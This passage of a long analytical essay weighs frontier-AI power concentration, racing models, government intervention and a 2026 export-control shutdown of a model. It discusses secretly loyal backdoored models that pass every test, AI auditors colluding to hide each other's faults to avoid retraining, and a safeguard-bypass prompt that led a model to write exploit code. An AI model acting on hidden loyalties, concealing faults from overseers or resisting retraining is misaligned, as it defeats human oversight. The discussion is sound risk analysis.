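Spillovers should matter more among the few companies with comparable compute, because a company that learns a rival's method can use it at the same scale. This may be part of why the top companies have stayed close in capability. These spillovers may not last, because if AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will carry knowledge from one employer to the next.

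### Why the same lead in months could matter more

Cotra observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Being a few months behind has been only a small disadvantage, because models improved only a limited amount in that time. During an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement, a lag of a few months could mean a much larger gap in capability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human AI researchers would quickly develop AI far more powerful than all its competitors' systems.

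A simple model shows how fast progress would have to be. Take four equal rivals whose capability doubles every T months, and a leader who follows the same path L months ahead of them. The leader has 2^(L/T) times the capability of each rival, so its share of the total is

2^(L/T) / (2^(L/T) + 4).

This is more than half when 2^(L/T) is greater than 4, which means when L is greater than 2T.

| Doubling time T | Leader's share, 3 months ahead | Leader's share, 6 months ahead |
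|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 23% | 26% |
| 6 months | 26% | 33% |
| 3 months | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 months | 50% | 80% |
| 1 month | 67% | 94% |

With a doubling time of a year, a three-month lead gives the leader barely more than the 20 per cent that each of the five actors would have if they were equal. With a doubling time of a month, the same lead gives the leader two-thirds of the total.

The lead required grows slowly with the number of rivals. With n equal rivals, the leader needs a lead of more than T × log₂ n, where T is the doubling time. Going from four rivals to eight raises the required lead from two doubling times to three. A policy that doubled the number of frontier companies would protect against one extra doubling of the leader's capability, provided the new companies were as capable as the existing ones.

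The model assumes that the five leading developers have equal compute. With its actual share of their compute, OpenAI would need models about 2.5 times as productive as the others' to reach half of the five developers' total output, which would take a lead of about 1.3 doubling times. SpaceXAI, which has 10 per cent of the compute, would need models nine times as productive and a lead of more than three doubling times.

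A second assumption is that the lead stays the same length. Copying can shorten it, but Epoch AI points out that a developer who learned a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. If three months is roughly the shortest lead that copying allows, capability has to double every six weeks for the leader in the table to reach half. Theft could shorten the lead further, since a thief who takes the finished parameters does not have to train anything.

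The lead can also get longer. In the model, rivals reach each level L months after the leader, whatever the leader does. A real leader might slow its rivals down by using its better AI to win customers, buy up chips or hire the best researchers.

The model also implies that the rivals have their own intelligence explosion L months later. Suppose all five start level, and the leader's capability then doubles every month for six months and stops. If the rivals go through the same process three months later, the leader has more than half of the total for five months, and the rivals draw level nine months after the start. Power might stay distributed in this way. 80,000 Hours likewise lists the possibility that an intelligence explosion fizzles out quickly and laggards catch up. A temporary majority is dangerous only if the leader can use it to do something with lasting effects.

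Like the earlier calculations from compute, the formula also leaves out tasks that only the strongest model can do at all.

### Keeping the best model inside

A leader can protect its lead by not releasing its best model, which stops rivals from distilling it or using it to speed up their own research. Cotra worries that a company with exclusive access to a huge superintelligent workforce might develop weapons that threaten the US military. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally.

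Companies already run models that they have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the scores of Anthropic's models over time. From the public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once in 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores no longer fit that explanation when internal models are included, and progress is clearly faster than before.

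Access to the same model would not make everyone equal either. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. That figure is rough, but a company can assign far more copies to a problem than any customer can afford.

A company that kept all its models secret would have to pay for its compute without revenue from sales, so a leader is more likely to delay a release or sell a weaker version than to withdraw from the market completely. Even a two-month delay matters if capability doubles every month.

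### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026 with access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

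The published estimate, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

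METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. In the most aggressive model from their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The company had earlier disclosed less in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might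 plausibly be higher. In another paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The balance between companies depends on whether all of them are speeding up or only one is. If all of them are, the lead in months stays the same but the gap in capability grows, as Cotra argues. If only one is, its lead in months grows too. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show which is happening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) looked at public models and found that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

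Doubling the rate of progress changes the balance very little by itself. In the example, it would cut the doubling time from 12 months to 6 and raise the share of a leader three months ahead from 23 to 26 per cent. For the leader to reach half, progress would have to run eight times as fast as it did at the start. But the 12-month starting point is arbitrary. If capability had already been doubling every six months, the same acceleration would cut the doubling time to three months, and the rate of progress would have to double only once more for the leader to reach half.

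### What limits the speed-up

How hard it is to go eight times as fast depends partly on compute. Cotra reasons from the premise that AI capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If half of past progress came from each, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling its speed takes nine times as much labour.

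Cotra then adds an allowance for diminishing returns, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and arrives at roughly a tenfold increase in labour. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, though both numbers are rough. Anthropic also measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads, which Campbell (2026) reports was 26 per cent in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

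By the same arithmetic, an eightfold speed-up would require algorithms to improve 15 times as fast, which would take about 225 times the original labour, before allowing for diminishing returns. It would take even more if experiments matter more than labour. The need for compute therefore greatly slows any developer who tries to pull ahead through better software alone. It also favours whoever already has the most chips, because they can run more experiments and more AI researchers.

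Many forecasters nevertheless expect AI labour to grow that much. Lifland and colleagues all predict that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Several of their methods give that year, but most extrapolate from short recent trends, and one gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would matter most here.

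### How a government could stop a company, or take its place

A company that pulled far ahead would still operate in a country with courts, police and an army. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Routes through the leaders of AI companies add up to only about 8 per cent. The main obstacle is the company's own government, which can notice the growing threat and stop it.

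Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. A government that steps in to stop a company may therefore become the dominant actor itself. In a comment on Cotra's June essay, a reader called Linch considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. In the United States, nationalisation would bring most of the world's AI compute under one command.

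These estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both conditions hold, the 23 per cent from this source falls to about 12. The figures also have wide ranges. nonplus combined gut estimates of the totals with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages, because people can debate the reason for it, which is that governments have force and companies mostly do not.

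That reason would fail if a company's leaders could turn the government's own force against it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make this easier, for company leaders or for officials already in power. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state could push for military systems that put the leader's orders above the law, and competition with other countries might lead armed forces to use these systems before adequate safeguards exist. After a coup, the same workforce could replace striking workers and even the people who helped carry it out.

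Secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because it would persist even if the government honestly tried to buy trustworthy systems. A chief executive could order the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and those models would then build the same loyalty into their successors. If AI had already replaced the human staff, no other person would need to know. The systems might pass every test and obey the law until breaking it served the executive. Davidson and colleagues see leaders within AI projects as the greatest danger here, ahead of foreign governments.

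The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few senior people could use superhuman strategy, persuasion and hacking to build power until a coup became possible. A lead in capability matters most directly here, because others with equally good AI could detect the attempt and resist it. 80,000 Hours notes that secret loyalties could also be very hard for outsiders to detect when one company has much more sophisticated AI than everyone else.

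Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a government that buys its AI from several independent suppliers would be harder to capture. But a small force can carry out a coup. 80,000 Hours points to past cases in which a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene. If a company with a tenth of the world's compute took control of the American government, and through it the rest of the American AI industry, it would go from far below the majority threshold to far above it without having outgrown any competitor.

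## Whether several strong actors are safer than one

Keeping every actor below the majority threshold is worthwhile only if several strong actors are safer than one. People who worry about AI disagree about this. Some fear a single winner most. Others expect rivalry to cause a disaster, or think that any AI strong enough to restrain the leader is too dangerous to have many owners.

### What rivals can do for everyone else

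Rival AI companies have the expertise to recognise malpractice in each other's models and a commercial reason to expose it, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) A sole developer could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its models, because few outsiders would know how to look for one.

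Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best systems rather than keep them to themselves, which leaves everyone else with more capability. A government could require a single project to sell access too, but Forethought thinks a government could drop that policy more easily than companies could ignore their competitors. Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this very uncertain.

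Several actors can also correct mistakes that one actor might never notice. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about projects that the non-profit Foresight Institute wants to fund, warns that a central organisation would test its systems less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to pass. It also warns that a single winner could make its values permanent. With several actors, people who disagree about religion, politics or the treatment of animals would be more likely to keep some room for their views, and the powerful would still have to deal with equals who could tell them they were wrong.

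Another objection to a single winner is that everyone else would be free only for as long as it permitted, even if it behaved well. Political philosophers compare this to the position of a well-treated slave, who is still not free. A company that grows by selling useful products gains power gradually through its customers' choices, but a project that suddenly became able to overrule every country would have gained that power without their consent. A coalition of many countries would be less objectionable than one company, but an intelligence explosion might leave no time to consult their citizens.

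### How racing raises the risk

Rivals near the front also have a reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

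A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain equals the loss when

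s = µ/(en).

At this level, no team can do better by changing its choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

When µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams both take full precautions (s = 1), so there is no risk. Five teams choose s = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity between the five lowers it to 20 per cent. A team with no rivals would always take full precautions, because it would win anyway.

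The risk also depends on what the teams know. With the same µ and e, the formulas for the three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the runner-up is close behind.

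Adding teams can make disaster less likely. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. If µ is 8 instead of 2, the chance of disaster in this situation is 1.6 per cent with five teams and 2.1 per cent with two.

The model leaves out the main reason for wanting a balance, which is that rivals could keep the winner from abusing its AI. It assumes that a winner whose AI works never abuses it, so it includes a harm of competition but none of the benefits. Its teams also choose their safety level only once and cannot respond to each other.

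*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. If that risk is high enough, racing is no longer a stable strategy, and the firms can keep to a pattern in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk they may either race or hold back, and at low levels they race. So rivals can restrain themselves without an outside authority if the risk is high enough. But firms that race forever under a small, constant risk will eventually have a disaster.

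Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines why companies hurry by modelling the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

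Companies hurry partly because each bears only part of the risk it creates, but in Gan's baseline the contest for commercial leadership accounts for more of the difference in pace, about 65 per cent when averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule. Adding companies makes each one race harder, mainly because there is a prize for coming first. One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

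There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but risked losing them the prize. In 2,888 choices by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference.

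The researchers found this pattern in exploratory analysis after their preregistered predictions failed, so it needs to be replicated. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, and people might be more or less careful with a danger that everyone shares. Still, the pattern fits what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, where a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials competing with other countries might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

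Racing is only partly an argument for having one actor, because much of it comes from the hope of becoming the only one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the race may produce AI that nobody controls, in which case no country would get the decisive advantage it was racing for.

### The argument for a single controller

Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that having one controller of artificial superintelligence (ASI) may be the least bad option. Herd expects that the first such systems will probably do what their owners tell them, and then asks whether they should have few owners or many.

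Herd's main argument is that an AI able to hold off the leader's AI could probably also invent new weapons or build a better AI. Herd compares such an AI to a gun that can become a nuclear weapon, unlike a rifle, which gives its owner a small, fixed amount of force. If most people had one, everyone's safety would depend on finding a defence against every weapon any of them might invent. The alternative would be to watch all factories and computers closely enough to stop anyone from making such weapons, but whoever ran that surveillance would have the concentrated power that wide ownership was supposed to avoid.

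If people were given weaker AI, it would have to be strong enough to counterbalance the leader but too weak to improve itself or produce superweapons. Herd doubts that anyone could keep its capabilities within such a narrow range.

Herd also thinks that a sole ruler would probably behave well. Herd argues that past rulers were cruel mostly because they feared being overthrown, wanted other people's labour and land, or had advisers who lied to them. On this view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd puts the chance of a good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent, but stresses how uncertain these estimates are. Herd would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

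On the forum LessWrong, Herd (2026) and a user named cousin_it debate how dangerous it would be if powerful AI took orders from only a handful of people. The main example cousin_it gives is King Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Since the ruler was the same man, cousin_it attributes the different treatment to how much power he had over each group. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need to extract from anyone. In response, cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and that this did not protect them. Herd replies that the United States wanted their land.

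He also doubts that the AI would give honest advice. Rulers have usually preferred people who agree with them, and will choose their AI the same way. One commenter asks what would become of a three-year-old who always got what they asked for, and suspects that an adult with unlimited power might not mature either.

The commenter cousin_it argues that what it takes to threaten the whole world keeps changing, because defences improve too. For example, someone else's AI might cure a virus that a terrorist made in a basement. Another commenter objects that defence has to work against every weapon, and that a single exception could be disastrous. cousin_it accepts that defence may not always win, but considers the danger from an all-powerful ruler much more certain.

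Herd's claims about psychology seem weaker than those about weapons. Nobody has ever held absolute power securely, so there is no direct evidence about what it does to people. And the ruler would first have to win power in the kind of competition that Herd thinks favours bad people and makes them worse.

The argument about weapons is harder to answer, but it applies mostly to very wide ownership. A balance between a few well-guarded projects would put dangerous AI in far fewer hands. In an earlier post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd thought the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments, though not indefinitely. Herd also says the choice would be unclear if there were no danger of AI pursuing its own goals. So the choice depends largely on whether having more AI systems reduces or increases that danger.

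### Whether AI systems would check each other

Suppose each advanced AI system has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that makes it act against people. If there are five systems and their faults are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is faulty, but less than a 1 per cent chance that most of them are. If instead half of the 10 per cent comes from a cause that affects every system at once, such as a flaw in a training method that all developers use, there is at least a 5 per cent chance that all five are faulty.

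| What it takes to cause a disaster | One system | Five systems, independent faults | Five systems, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty system | 10% | 41% | 28% |
| A majority of faulty systems | 10% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Only faulty systems | 10% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Five AI systems are more dangerous than one if a single faulty system can cause a disaster by itself, but much safer if the sound systems can contain a faulty one. A shared cause of faults takes away about half of that benefit, and adding a sixth or a twentieth system would hardly reduce the remaining 5 per cent risk.

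Faults in different developers' models may well have shared causes, because developers hire each other's staff, adopt each other's methods and sometimes distil each other's models. Faults can also spread through public text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which began calling itself Sydney in early 2023 and became moody, defensive and sometimes manipulative. Users posted their conversations and journalists wrote about them, so the character entered the data on which developers trained later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave in a similar way. Sydney did little real harm, but a trait that is harder to notice could spread in the same way.

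*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier models on a version of the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had used with people. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than those of human players. This is only weak evidence that rival systems would fail together, because extreme strategies can still differ, such as always choosing the safe option or never choosing it.

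Systems with different faults might also cooperate against people. Suppose a company uses a competitor's model to audit its own. The audit works only if the competitor's model reports what it finds. If both models act to avoid retraining, each might improve its chances by not reporting the other's faults.

People often fail to cooperate because they cannot be sure what others will do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI systems able to read each other's code could overcome this problem, since each could verify how the other would respond. The post presents this as an advantage, because people could use such systems to make agreements they would not otherwise trust. But the same ability would help AI systems just as much in agreeing to deceive their owners. If they did, a balance between companies would provide little protection, even if every company tried to restrain the others.

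This also makes shares harder to measure. If ten companies each owned a tenth of the world's compute and all ran the same model, ownership would be well balanced, but all ten would be exposed to the same model's faults.

### How a balance could leave most people powerless

Kulveit and colleagues think that most people could gradually lose their influence even if every AI system obeys its owner and no owner dominates. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so companies need people as workers and as customers. If AI took over these roles, companies would have less reason to care what people want. Their argument about states is much the same as Ball's.

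A balance of power does not stop this process, and competition between equals may even speed it up. A company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that automates them. A monopolist could move slowly without losing to a rival. In the debate with Herd, cousin_it makes a similar point about competing rulers, and expects the winners to be those who spend the least on ordinary people.

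Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and culture won't necessarily keep each other in check, because one institution's influence on another can hurt people as easily as help them. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Attempts to fix one institution can also make another more dangerous. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the problem of lost wages, but people then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their work or taxes. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

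Every actor could stay below the majority threshold while most people had no say. If twenty companies each had 5 per cent of AI capability, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be only 500, far below the level at which anyone could have a majority. People outside those companies might still have no AI capability.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress will continue. If progress stopped before AI could replace most workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain rich through investments or government payments, at least in the milder version of their scenario. Voters could also use their remaining influence to secure legal protections before it declines, though their paper says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for this. These points don't strengthen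 the case for a single ruler, who would need ordinary people even less. They mean that a balance between organisations has to come with some way for people to control those organisations.

### When a balance helps

The risk of disaster depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if e is 1 and everyone's capability is public, a leader whose capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A leader who is ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions. The race is therefore most dangerous when it is close, which is also when nobody dominates.

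A large lead has the opposite problem, because one side is likely to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country with a lead of Δ a probability of winning of 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) if both sides pause, where e is here the mathematical constant and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. A lead of σ gives the country a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 3σ gives it 95 per cent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that whether the first project can then dominate everyone depends on how fast, large and concentrated the intelligence explosion is.

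A moderate lead is safer when rivals are less hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes earlier modelling in which a larger gap between rivals reduced the risk if enmity was low but increased it if enmity was high.

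The safety of having several strong actors also depends on how likely a first strike is to succeed. Suppose that living with a rival is worth 0.8 to an actor and total control is worth 1, while a failed attack, or an attack by the rival, leaves it with nothing. If a first strike works 60 per cent of the time, the actor should strike once it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the rival will. Fear can therefore start a war that neither side wants. If a first strike works only 20 per cent of the time, the actor should wait unless it thinks the rival is more than 75 per cent likely to attack. If a first strike works 90 per cent of the time, the actor should attack even a peaceful rival. A balance is therefore much more stable when defence is easy, and a sudden jump in capability can upset it by making others fear what the leader will do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that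 countries with nuclear weapons might attack first if they believed that a single project was about to take over.

Models differ on whether actors should be able to see each other's strength. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own, because teams cut corners when they learn they are close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model, so the more capable side does not always win. Public knowledge of strength is then safer than private knowledge, because some rivals learn they are far apart and compete less hard. The exception is when a small lead almost guarantees a win.

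Visibility matters even more when actors can respond to each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay between building a capability and revealing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a long period of uncertainty about the technology makes miscalculation more likely. Weaker actors also cannot join forces against a leader whose strength they do not know. Openness seems to help if actors can use what they learn to agree on limits or form alliances, and to do harm if they can only speed up their own development.

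## What releasing models spreads, and what it leaves concentrated

If safety depends on having several strong actors, one way to create them is to give the technology away. OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, started with this plan. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code.

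In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, explained their reasoning. Musk thought that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day, but said that everyone would be able to use it, not just Google. When the interviewer asked whether this would also help a villain, Altman answered that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people together contain the few who are dangerous, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI far stronger than all the rest.

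Alexander replied that the plan to share AI makes sense only if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. Sharing it would then stop anyone from gaining too much power as its sole owner. If AI went from weak to superhuman within weeks, people would have no time to use their own copies against each other. The least careful developer would also determine how soon a new AI was run, because anyone could run the published design while its inventors were still testing it.

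### From publishing research to selling a service

OpenAI soon changed what it meant by openness. In early 2017, according to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised that artificial general intelligence would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a non-profit. OpenAI published this account after Musk sued it, and included an email in which Ilya Sutskever, the company's first research director, told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sutskever wrote that everyone should benefit from the finished technology but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

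OpenAI's 2018 Charter takes a similar position. In it, the company promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but expects safety and security concerns to reduce what it publishes. It also promises that if any safety-conscious project comes close to general AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would make racing less dangerous, but it would leave fewer strong actors, which fits badly with the founders' preference for many AIs.

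In April 2026, Altman again wrote that power over superintelligence should be decentralised among people. He now proposes giving them "easy-to-use AI systems with a lot of compute power" and making decisions about AI democratically, rather than leaving them to the laboratories alone. He mentions publishing model parameters only when recalling that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing those of GPT-2, an early language model. He now calls that worry misplaced. He can also imagine periods in which OpenAI gives users less power in exchange for more resilience.

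The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman contrasts control by a few companies with control by the public, but does not consider a market of many competing providers. OpenAI can therefore remain a central supplier while describing itself as a force for decentralisation. The article also asks how democratic decision-making fits with the millions that AI laboratories are spending on lobbying.

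The criticism rests on Buterin's distinction between using a technology and controlling it. A provider decides what its model will refuse, how much each customer may use and what happens to the customer's data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), for example, says that the company keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. There may be good reasons for such rules, and customers can still do a great deal with a rented model, but they cannot use it to restrain the provider, because the provider can switch it off.

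### The Fable 5 shutdown

A government can also control access to a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

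Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, Americans included, because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The directive did not itself order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm warned that many affected companies might not know where they depended on the model. An internal tool or automated agent may send requests to the model without anyone opening Claude, and a foreign employee who uses such a tool could put the company in breach of the order.

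The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute. They had found a prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the directive took away an ability that people could still get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company it did not cover.

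Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says these include giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and significant compute for government testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests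 (Fortune, 2026). DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

One letter to one company cut off a model worldwide within hours, and the users and their governments had no say in it. The shutdown was so broad partly because Anthropic did not check users' nationality. If it had, only Americans would have kept the model, which would have disrupted fewer people but made the balance of power between countries more uneven. If companies now add these checks, a selective cut-off will be easier next time.

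The damage was limited because customers could switch to other models from Anthropic and its competitors. A balance among providers therefore gives users some protection even when each provider fully controls its own model. But the directive did not bar Anthropic's American staff, so the company could presumably keep using its best model while its customers could not.

It is harder to say whether the government was wrong to act. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and its main objection was that this order followed no transparent legal process. Open weights would not have protected everyone. People who had already downloaded a model could have kept running it, but the government could have ordered American hosting companies to stop serving it to their customers.

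### What a release hands over

Publishing a model's parameters gives the recipient several powers that a customer lacks.

| Power over the model | Customer of a closed service | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | On the provider's terms | With enough hardware |
| Examine its inner workings | No | Yes |
| Retrain it | Only as far as the provider offers | Yes |
| Keep it if the supplier objects | No | Yes |
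| Repeat the original training | No | Usually not |
| Get the next version | If the provider sells it | If the developer publishes it |

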